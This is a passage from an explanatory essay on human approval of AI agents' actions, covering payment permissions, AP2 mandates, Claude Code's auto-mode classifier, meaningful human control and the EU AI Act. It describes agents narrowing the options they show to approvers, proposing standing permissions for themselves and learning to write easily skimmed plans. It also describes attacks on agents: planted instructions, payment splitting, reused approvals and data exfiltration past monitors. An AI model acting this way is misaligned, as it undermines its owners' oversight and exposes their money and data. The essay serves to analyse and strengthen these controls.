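amount:    up to 100.00 per payment               may vary
note:      up to 80 characters                    may vary
uses:      at most 10
total:     at most 600.00
valid:     this session only, until 18:00
```

The courier and the figures are invented, but the split between fixed and variable fields follows ASU's rules. According to Kodathala and colleagues, recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses always stay fixed. Only amounts and free text may vary, up to a cap and a maximum length respectively. The owner uses a passkey to sign a digest of these limits along with the first payment, so the agent can't widen them later.

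Strict limits make a permission safer but less useful. A permission built from the Harlow Print payment would also be limited to that invoice number, so it wouldn't cover next month's invoice. A developer could classify the invoice number as free text, but then the permission would no longer restrict which debt the payment settles.

Kodathala and colleagues tested standing permissions against an attack that tries to reuse an earlier approval for a different recipient. For a simulated approver who read the screen but sometimes missed a changed recipient, offering a permission reduced the attack's success rate from 0.20 to 0.00. For a careless approver who accepted 30% of requests unread, it raised the rate from 0.30 to 0.70. When this approver accepted a permission unread, they also accepted all its later uses. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the drop from 0.20 to 0.00 is a difference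 of only four attacks. The careless approver's result is more worrying because many people who want fewer prompts have already stopped reading them.

A permission also saves effort only if similar actions recur. Permissions made no difference in the researchers' simulation of fatigue because none of the tasks repeated a similar action. Likewise, reusing past decisions only for exact matches would have skipped very few code reviews.

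### Why a permission needs a running total

A limit on each payment doesn't limit the total. Suppose the executor allows payments of up to 100 dollars without asking and also limits the running total to 200 dollars. The agent then makes several payments of 60 dollars:

| Payment | Within the 100-dollar limit? | Running total | Within the 200-dollar limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 60 | Yes |
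| Second | Yes | 120 | Yes |
| Third | Yes | 180 | Yes |
| Fourth | Yes | 240 | No, so the owner must approve |

Without the running total, the agent could pay 240 dollars, or any larger amount, without the owner seeing a request. This is called *splitting*. In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, splitting succeeded every time without a limit on the total and never with one.

ASU's default limit is 200 dollars or five actions in ten minutes, counting everything the user's agents do except reading. Exceeding it requires a new approval, even if a standing permission would otherwise apply. An agent could still spend 1,200 dollars in an hour without exceeding this limit, so a firm also needs a daily or monthly limit, or a total limit in the permission itself.

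### Broad permissions in practice

People often give coding agents much broader permissions than ASU's. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule allowing some terminal commands without a prompt. Most of these rules allowed a programming-language interpreter, which can run almost any command, so users who wanted to stop approving routine scripts had in effect approved nearly everything. Auto mode ignores such rules, but they apply again when the user leaves it.

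Permissions also tend to accumulate. Wang and colleagues found no production system with a systematic way to narrow them after a series of "always allow" clicks. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposals from research, and only 6 clearly let users change or withdraw a permission. An expiry time, as in the courier example, makes a forgotten permission less dangerous.

### Payments approved in advance

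The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, applies standing permissions to shopping. The user signs limits in advance, and the merchant and payment companies check each purchase against those limits. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of asking an agent to buy two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000.

The signed approvals are called *mandates*. An *open* mandate contains limits for a future purchase, and a *closed* mandate authorizes one particular purchase.

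| Mandate | Who checks it | What the open version can limit | What the closed version binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | The merchant | Merchants, items and quantities | The merchant's signed cart |
| Payment | The card provider and other payment companies | Payees, amount, budget, dates and frequency | The payee, exact amount, payment method and same cart |

When the user is present, a trusted screen shows the finished cart and the user signs both closed mandates. This is ordinary approval of one exact action. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the screen to run on ordinary code, without a language model.

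When the user is away, the process goes as follows:

1. The trusted screen shows the proposed limits, and the user signs the open mandates. These include the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.
2. The agent finds the tickets, and the merchant signs a cart.
3. The agent signs the closed mandates for that cart with its own key.
4. The merchant and the payment companies check the signatures, that both mandates refer to the same cart, and that the purchase is within the user's limits.

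A merchant that can't tell whether a purchase satisfies the limits can ask the user to return and approve it.

According to *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), the user signs before the cart exists. The signature can therefore show that the user accepted the limits, but not that they saw these tickets. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), which examined an earlier version of AP2 with different mandates, points out that valid signatures don't make the information behind a mandate trustworthy. AP2 also lets the agent's provider sign for the user, in which case an outsider has to trust the provider's account of what the user approved.

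Developers who adopt AP2 have to keep some records themselves, because enforcing a budget requires adding up earlier payments. When Kodathala and colleagues tested version 0.2 without storing that history, two payments that were each within the budget both passed without a check on their total. The protocol did reject their attempts to change a fixed payee or currency. AP2 also counts how often an agent presents a mandate, while the firm cares about which payments went through, and *ActWithin* (2026) notes that a developer has to reconcile the two.

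AP2 also tells an agent not to use an open mandate for overlapping purchases. But the protocol treats the agent as a possible attacker, so it can't rely on the agent to follow this rule. According to *ActWithin*, AP2's developer guidance recommends ordinary software checks around the agent's signing key.

Version 0.2 of AP2, still current in late November 2026, added support for purchases made while the user is away. Google released it while donating the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, whose payments working group is developing it further, together with a related design from Mastercard. UCP, a broader shopping protocol, has an extension that carries AP2 mandates. In early 2026, *SoK* found no widely adopted implementation. The protocol has since gained important backers among standards bodies and payment companies, but their support doesn't show how many people use it to buy things.

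### Approving a whole plan

A person can review all of an agent's planned actions together instead of approving them one at a time. The owner of the small firm could approve Friday's twelve invoices on one screen with one fingerprint. Seeing them together also makes it easier to notice an unusually large payment or a second payment to the same vendor. Claude Code's users already reject plans far more often than individual actions.

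Approving a plan controls more of what the agent does when the plan is specific. If the plan lists twelve exact payments, the executor can compute a digest of the whole list and refuse anything that isn't on it. If the plan is "pay this week's bills", someone has to decide whether each payment belongs to it. Leaving that decision to the agent removes most of the protection, because a redirected agent can describe almost any payment as a bill.

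Exact plans work well for invoices but poorly for open-ended tasks. A developer can't list every command needed to fix a bug before knowing the cause. Wang and colleagues argue that approval in advance can't fully cover such work, because agents discover new subtasks and change their plans as they go. An agent could ask again after every change, but that would bring back many of the approval prompts.

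Changing an approved list can also leave the old version valid. Suppose the owner approves the twelve payments, then corrects one and approves the new list. If the old list is still valid, the executor might pay both the original amount and the corrected one. *ActWithin* analyzes the risk of wrong payments in such batches. The risk from outdated payments disappears if the system ensures they can no longer be executed, for example by checking the current plan in time. In an executor like ASU, approving the new list should therefore cancel the old one, apart from payments already made.

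### Letting a model approve

The remaining option is to have a program review requests. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic's classifier reviews the actions that the earlier tiers don't allow automatically. Its instructions are to judge what an action would really do and whether the user authorized it, and they are deliberately strict. For instance, a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting a batch of them.

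The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore can't argue for an action, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach the classifier directly. However, the classifier also lacks useful context. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it. A separate filter checks web pages, files and other tool results for planted instructions and warns the agent about them.

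The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans toward blocking. If it would block the action, it considers the same information again with written reasoning. Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Simulated data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of test cases | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
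| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second step removes most of the false alarms but also reverses some correct blocks. The 17% is uncertain because it represents only about nine actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. One user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", which the classifier treated as permission to overwrite the project's history. The same problem arises when a person approves a loosely worded plan.

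After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if no user is available. In the August version, the classifier is also designed never to approve certain actions, including sending code or secrets to outsiders. Users who want such an action must leave auto mode or run it themselves.

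Anthropic has since published further tests, in which the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after improvements. These attacks were much more hostile than an agent's usual mistakes, so 7% isn't an estimate of the classifier's miss rate in ordinary work.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested planted instructions in a study that Anthropic commissioned:

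| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without a reviewer | With an automated reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Three recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks by themselves, so their result is weak evidence of how well the classifier works. Codex's reviewer made a much larger difference, stopping more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The test used versions from July, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

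Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team subscriptions on August 14, 2026. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps on those plans the following week. Administrators at larger organizations receive notice before the default changes. With auto mode on, an agent in one of these apps may rarely ask its user for approval, and then mainly when the classifier keeps blocking it.

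### What remains when a model approves

A model can replace the person as approver without weakening the rest of the proposal design. The executor can still hold the credentials, tie each approval to one action and use it only once. If a model wrongly approves the payment to Harlow Print, the agent still can't change the account afterwards or pay again. The approval screen still matters because the 15 models tested as approvers caught far more harmful actions from a trusted display than from the agent's description.

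Claude Code offers less of this protection because it typically runs terminal commands with the developer's own credentials. When its classifier misses a harmful command, that command may run with all the access required to do damage.

A model approver doesn't tire, so it reviews the two-hundredth action as carefully as the first, and in Anthropic's controlled test it caught far more dangerous commands than people did. But Wang and colleagues give two reasons to keep people involved. A user's request often leaves out information that no model can recover, such as which of two similar projects still matters, and text that deceives the agent may also deceive the model reviewing it. Hiding web pages from the reviewer reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the agent can copy a stranger's words into the action itself, for example as the body of an email.

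If a program signs a receipt instead of the owner, the receipt can prove that the program accepted the payment under a particular policy, but the firm's accountant can no longer use it to show that the owner agreed to the payment.

Using a model as the approver also changes which actions people see. If users hear only about the actions the model blocks, nobody reviews the ones it wrongly allows unless someone checks the records later. *SoK* distinguishes agents whose users approve exceptions from agents that act within a policy while people review them periodically. A model approver moves a system toward periodic review, which works only if someone does the reviewing.

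Some companies combine automatic and manual approval. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed users at three of Anthropic's customers for the company's promotional article *Running auto mode in production*. The users are enthusiastic about auto mode but still make some decisions themselves. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs all his own coding in auto mode but checks the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, doesn't let auto mode approve emails or chat messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto, which makes business software, switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks every action by hand.

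## Whether approval gives people meaningful control

A company that sells a proposal-only agent can argue that its customers stay in control because the agent can only ask. The argument has five premises:

1. Nothing runs without approval.
2. The approver understands each action.
3. The approver can realistically refuse.
4. The proposals fairly represent the available options.
5. A series of acceptable actions adds up to an acceptable result.

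Engineers can ensure that the first premise holds if every route to the effect passes through the executor. The other premises also depend on what the approver knows and can realistically do, which proposals the agent submits, and what earlier actions have already changed.

### Tracking and tracing

The phrase *meaningful human control* comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where many governments and scholars endorsed it before anyone had a detailed theory of what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to provide one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They point out that a person can be "in the loop" and still lack the information or options to influence what happens, like an operator who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful control, building on a theory of moral responsibility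 by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza.

The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. The test is what the system would have done if the reasons or facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photos. It gave the right answers, but only because most wolf photos had snow in the background, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

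The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may hold them responsible for those effects.

For the 500-dollar payment to Harlow Print, tracking means that the payment should stop if there is a good reason to stop it:

| If this were the case | What stops the payment |
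|---|---|
| The account number on the request belonged to a forger | The owner notices the new account, or the executor checks it against the firm's vendor records |
| The bookkeeper had already paid by check | The executor checks the invoice again before paying |
| The owner was disputing the quality of the printing | The owner thinks of the dispute when the request arrives |

An owner who approves requests without reading them would pay during the dispute and might also pay the forger. On most days the right payment would still go out, just as the software was right about most photos.

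Tracing can fail even if everyone is competent. Suppose the agent's developer knows that a doctored invoice can redirect the agent, but assumes owners check account numbers. The owner accepts responsibility for the firm's payments, but assumes the agent checks them. If neither can see the whole problem, nobody meets the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate it.

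Neither condition requires a person to approve every action. Some scholars of autonomous weapons think a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, while others think proper planning is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can have control from a distance, but doubt that existing military procedures give commanders enough understanding of their weapons. By this standard, an owner who sets sensible limits on courier payments may have more control over a payment she never sees than over one she approves without reading.

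Control doesn't make the result good, either. An owner who knowingly uses the agent to pay a bribe has control over that payment.

### What a receipt shows about responsibility

A signed receipt helps with tracing because it links the payment to one approver's passkey. This narrows an investigation considerably, especially when several people at a firm approve payments.

An owner who checked every digit of a payment and one who tapped "approve" during a phone call leave equally valid receipts. Whether the approval reflected the owner's reasons depends on what she would have done if the payment had been wrong, and one receipt can't show that. The evidence would have to cover many decisions, including some on requests she should have refused.

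Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent harm, not just someone to blame afterwards. They also warn that holding people legally responsible when they lacked the necessary knowledge and opportunity can be unfair and hard to enforce in court. Receipts could make this mistake more likely, because the owner's signature is easy to find, while the developer who put the account number in small print at the bottom of the screen may have left no comparable record.

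### How understanding fades

A trusted display gives approvers accurate information, but they still need to know enough about the work to judge it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an *irony of automation*: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, yet they have to take over in the rare cases it can't handle.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) concludes that, with AI agents, "oversight degrades the overseer". An owner who pays her own invoices learns what a supplier such as Harlow Print usually charges and what its invoices look like. After a year of approving an agent's payments, she may have forgotten both, but the firm needs her judgment when an invoice is unusual.

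The evidence that people get worse at catching bad proposals as they keep approving them is suggestive but mostly indirect. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into automation, studies of people who rely too much on AI answers, and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. They also cite a more closely related study, in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. None of this research measures how much approvers' ability to catch bad proposals declines over months.

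The paper collects remedies from several fields:

| Kind of remedy | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Approvers write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or say what evidence would change their minds |
| Choice of decisions | Approvers see only what needs human judgment, in sensible batches, after software has checked the rest |
| Monitoring | The organization watches for reviews that get faster or refusals that get rarer, and plants known errors |
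| Training | Approvers regularly do the underlying work without AI, and practice judging its output |
| Scheduling | Approvers take breaks, rotate between tasks and share long shifts |
| Role design | Approvers have the right expertise and gain nothing from saying yes |

Planted errors look especially useful for payments. A firm could occasionally insert an invoice with an altered account number and set the executor never to pay it. This would show how often the owner catches such changes and give her a reason to keep reading requests, because bad ones would be less rare. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring approvers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing well. They also report early evidence that users tend to dislike designs that reduce overreliance. They argue for combining these remedies but don't test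 the combination.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people using a search engine evaluate results, while with an agent they must authorize steps in a plan already under way. Authorizing steps is harder, but we can't infer from that how well people will eventually do it. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but note that explanations can be wrong, and that no interface can fix an exhausting shift or an approver's lack of relevant expertise.

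### Whether the approver can refuse

Every approval screen has a "deny" button, but denying an action may cause the reviewer more trouble than approving it. Suppose a firm's bookkeeper approves payments prepared by an agent and has a target of clearing all invoices by Friday. Refusing a payment means calling the vendor, explaining the decision to the owner and perhaps missing the target, while approving it takes a second. If a payment later turns out to be wrong, the bookkeeper can point out that the agent prepared it.

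Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing targets that reward volume and separating the approver from anyone who benefits from the approval. The second is difficult in a small firm and impossible for a developer who approves commands for their own project, because they want the task finished and are the only person available to stop it.

An approver also needs another way to get the work done after refusing. If nobody at the firm remembers how to make a payment by hand, refusing means that the vendor doesn't get paid. Skill loss therefore makes refusal harder as well as less likely. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that pilots should check before a flight that the cockpit's systems will let them do what they ought to do in an emergency, and that designers have a duty to make such checks possible. The firm's owner could likewise refuse a few harmless requests before relying on the agent,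 to see whether work can continue without it.

Timing also affects how much control approval gives people. If a request arrives five minutes before a late fee applies, the owner can still refuse, but she has no time to investigate.

### Who chooses the options

An approver accepts or rejects a proposal that the agent chose to make. The agent's choice can decide the outcome even if everything the approver sees is true.

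Suppose the owner wants brochures that are worth 600 dollars to her. Harlow Print charges 500 dollars, and an equally good printer, Finch Press, charges 420. She would gain 100 dollars from the first offer and 180 from the second. The agent proposes only Harlow Print. She approves because the price is correct, the account is genuine and the brochures are worth more to her than they cost. If she approves any offer that is better than having no brochures, the agent decides which printer she uses.

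Political scientists call this power *agenda-setting*. An agent can exercise it in several ways, without making false statements or having bad motives. It might stop searching after finding one printer. It could mention Finch Press but describe Harlow Print first and at greater length. Or it could propose a 250-dollar deposit to Harlow Print and leave the rest for later. If the owner then discovers Finch Press, finishing the job with Harlow Print would cost another 250 dollars and switching would cost 420, so she will sensibly stay.

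Training could strengthen the effect. Mitchell and colleagues describe the risk of a feedback loop, which they have not observed, in which developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them. Because tired approvers accept confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, the agent would learn to produce more of them, which would encourage less careful review.

Here the approver needs information about the alternatives. Binding and receipts don't help, because the action that runs is already the one that was approved. Mitchell and colleagues suggest showing several options instead of one recommendation, and asking people for their own view first. An owner who had written down "about 400 dollars" would have questioned Harlow Print's price. Several options from the same agent are less reassuring, since it could show the option it recommends beside two poor ones. A trusted display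 could use the executor's records to list the suppliers the agent actually contacted. For a large purchase, the owner could get a quote herself.

Responsibility for a choice can also lie with whoever framed it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recall a philosophical example in which a captain forces Jim to pick one prisoner to be shot, or else all of them will die. Jim picks, but the responsibility traces back to the captain, who created the choice. An agent can't bear responsibility as the captain does, so responsibility for the brochures would trace back to whoever decided how the agent searches and what it recommends.

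### Oracles and tools

Long before language models could make payments, researchers debated whether an AI that only advises is safe. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, analyzed the *oracle*, an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an AI that acts freely, but would still be potentially dangerous. According to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, the paper discusses how an oracle could exploit its users' psychological weaknesses. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, warn that an oracle judged on the accuracy of its predictions has an incentive to influence events through its answers.

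Also in 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for *tool AI*. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to use or ignore. Both a tool and an agent calculate which action would score best. The tool then summarizes the calculation for the user, while the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky expected that programmers could separate the two steps in most software, and saw no reason for the summary to be deceptive.

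In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that people will choose AIs that act without waiting for approval, partly because they are faster. If human review takes up half the time of a process, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the process's speed. As the AI gets faster, review accounts for more of the remaining delay, and removing the reviewer becomes more tempting. Gwern also argues that acting makes an AI more capable, because it can choose which data to collect and which experiments to run. In chess played by teams of people and computers, the human contribution shrank until people mostly added mistakes. Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the shift to AIs that act.

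Current practice gives both sides some support. Karnofsky's two steps correspond to an agent that writes a proposal and an executor that carries it out, and developers have shown that they can keep the two separate. A commenter in *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, a discussion of Karnofsky's essay, added that a tool would separate finding an answer from deciding how to present it. A trusted display makes this separation for a single action. But Karnofsky's expectation of honest summaries doesn't hold when a stranger's text has redirected the agent, and a display can't show an option that the agent never proposed.

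Gwern could support the economic argument against human approval by citing the growing use of automated approvers and the many users who turn approval off. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* similarly argues that AI companies build agents because their users want them and it makes business sense. The economic argument has held up well as a prediction, but it is a weaker reason not to require approval for a few important actions. An agent can read, search and run tests without approval and still wait for the owner before sending money, so human review slows only part of the work.

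Proposals themselves can also create pressure to remove approval. According to *Tools want to become agents*, a tool that looks for the best plan may find that the plan should use the tool itself as an agent. In an approval system, an agent might similarly propose a standing permission for itself. The proposal may be honest and the permission may save time, but if the owner approves it, they see fewer of the agent's later actions.

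### When acceptable steps add up to a forbidden result

Approving actions one at a time does not give people meaningful control if each action looks acceptable but the combination is not. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the detailed invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved, the tool is allowed and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains what the user wanted to keep private.

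The Cumulative Consent Ledger records what the agent's tools did rather than the agent's account of what it did. When the agent creates a file, the ledger links it to everything the agent used to make it. Before an important action, a monitor computes the combined effect of the agent's actions and compares it with the user's restrictions. The result is "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown".

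The approval screen omits this verdict and shows the user's restriction word for word, the exact pending action, and one statement of what that action and the earlier steps would do together, with links to the events it is based on. In the example, the statement is that the attachment contains material from the raw invoice rows and would now go to the auditor.

Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the screen on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per version. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions.

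| What participants saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized by the ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

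Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of organizing it is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ranges from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on links across several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

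Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, in a test where they had good reason to be suspicious. They would probably do worse at work, where unsafe requests are much rarer.

The researchers also let the monitor block actions by itself in tests with two small open models. The number of attack runs that ended in an unsafe action fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 with one model and from 58 to 7 with the other. Each model completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. In a separate test with 80 cumulative violations, the monitor detected 69 with its memory of earlier steps and 16 without it. When records were incomplete, blocking every "unknown" result cut the share of legitimate tasks completed to 76.7%.

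The monitor can enforce only restrictions that the user has stated. If the user had never mentioned summary totals, the monitor would have had nothing to compare the file with. Some bad results also break no rule. The owner might approve a year of reasonable orders from Harlow Print and find that the firm now depends on one printer, which she would never have agreed to if asked directly. To notice this, she would have to look occasionally at the whole year's orders, and no single approval request prompts her to do that.

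### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* AI systems. These include systems that screen CVs, grade exams or assess loan applications (Euronews, *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, 2025). An agent that pays a small firm's printing bill probably isn't high-risk, but an agent that decides who gets a loan could be.

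The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
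- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop the system safely.

Article 14 is closer to the premises about understanding and refusal than to the first premise. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. It also doesn't mention fair options, although an overseer who can't see the alternatives would find it hard to interpret a recommendation.

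These rules don't apply yet. They were due to take effect for many high-risk systems on August 2, 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed that date to December 2, 2027, for systems with listed uses such as those above, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

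Being aware of automation bias may not prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law focuses too much on the companies that provide AI systems and too little on how design and context cause the bias. It also discusses the difficulty of enforcing an awareness requirement. An employer might satisfy an inspector by holding a training session without changing the approver's deadlines.

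### The case for imperfect approval

Approval can be useful even if it doesn't satisfy all five premises. A pause before an irreversible action gives someone a chance to stop it and allows time for new information to arrive. Approval also leaves a record, which can reveal a pattern of bad proposals even if each one was approved carelessly. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) cites an earlier recommendation by Shavit and colleagues to require human approval for consequential or irreversible actions.

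People stop some unsafe actions even when the approval screen shows them little. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, participants who saw only a short description refused 54 of 120 unsafe requests. This was a favorable test because half of all the requests were unsafe. Still, without an approval step, all 120 would have gone through unless something else blocked them.

Critics can argue that weak approval is worse than none if it persuades a company to give its agent more power, or leaves the approver to blame for mistakes they had no real chance of catching. Both dangers are serious, but they depend on treating approval as a stronger check than it is. A company could keep the approval step but set the agent's limits as if the approver will miss most problems.

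By a rough calculation, even a weak approver is worth having when a harmful request would be expensive. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and the approver catches 13.6% of the harmful ones, as Anthropic's testers did. Review then saves an average of $1.36 per request if a harmful request would cost $10,000, but less than one cent if it would cost $50. Spending ten seconds on each request costs about ten cents for someone who earns $36 an hour, so this approver should review the large payments and leave the small ones to fixed limits.
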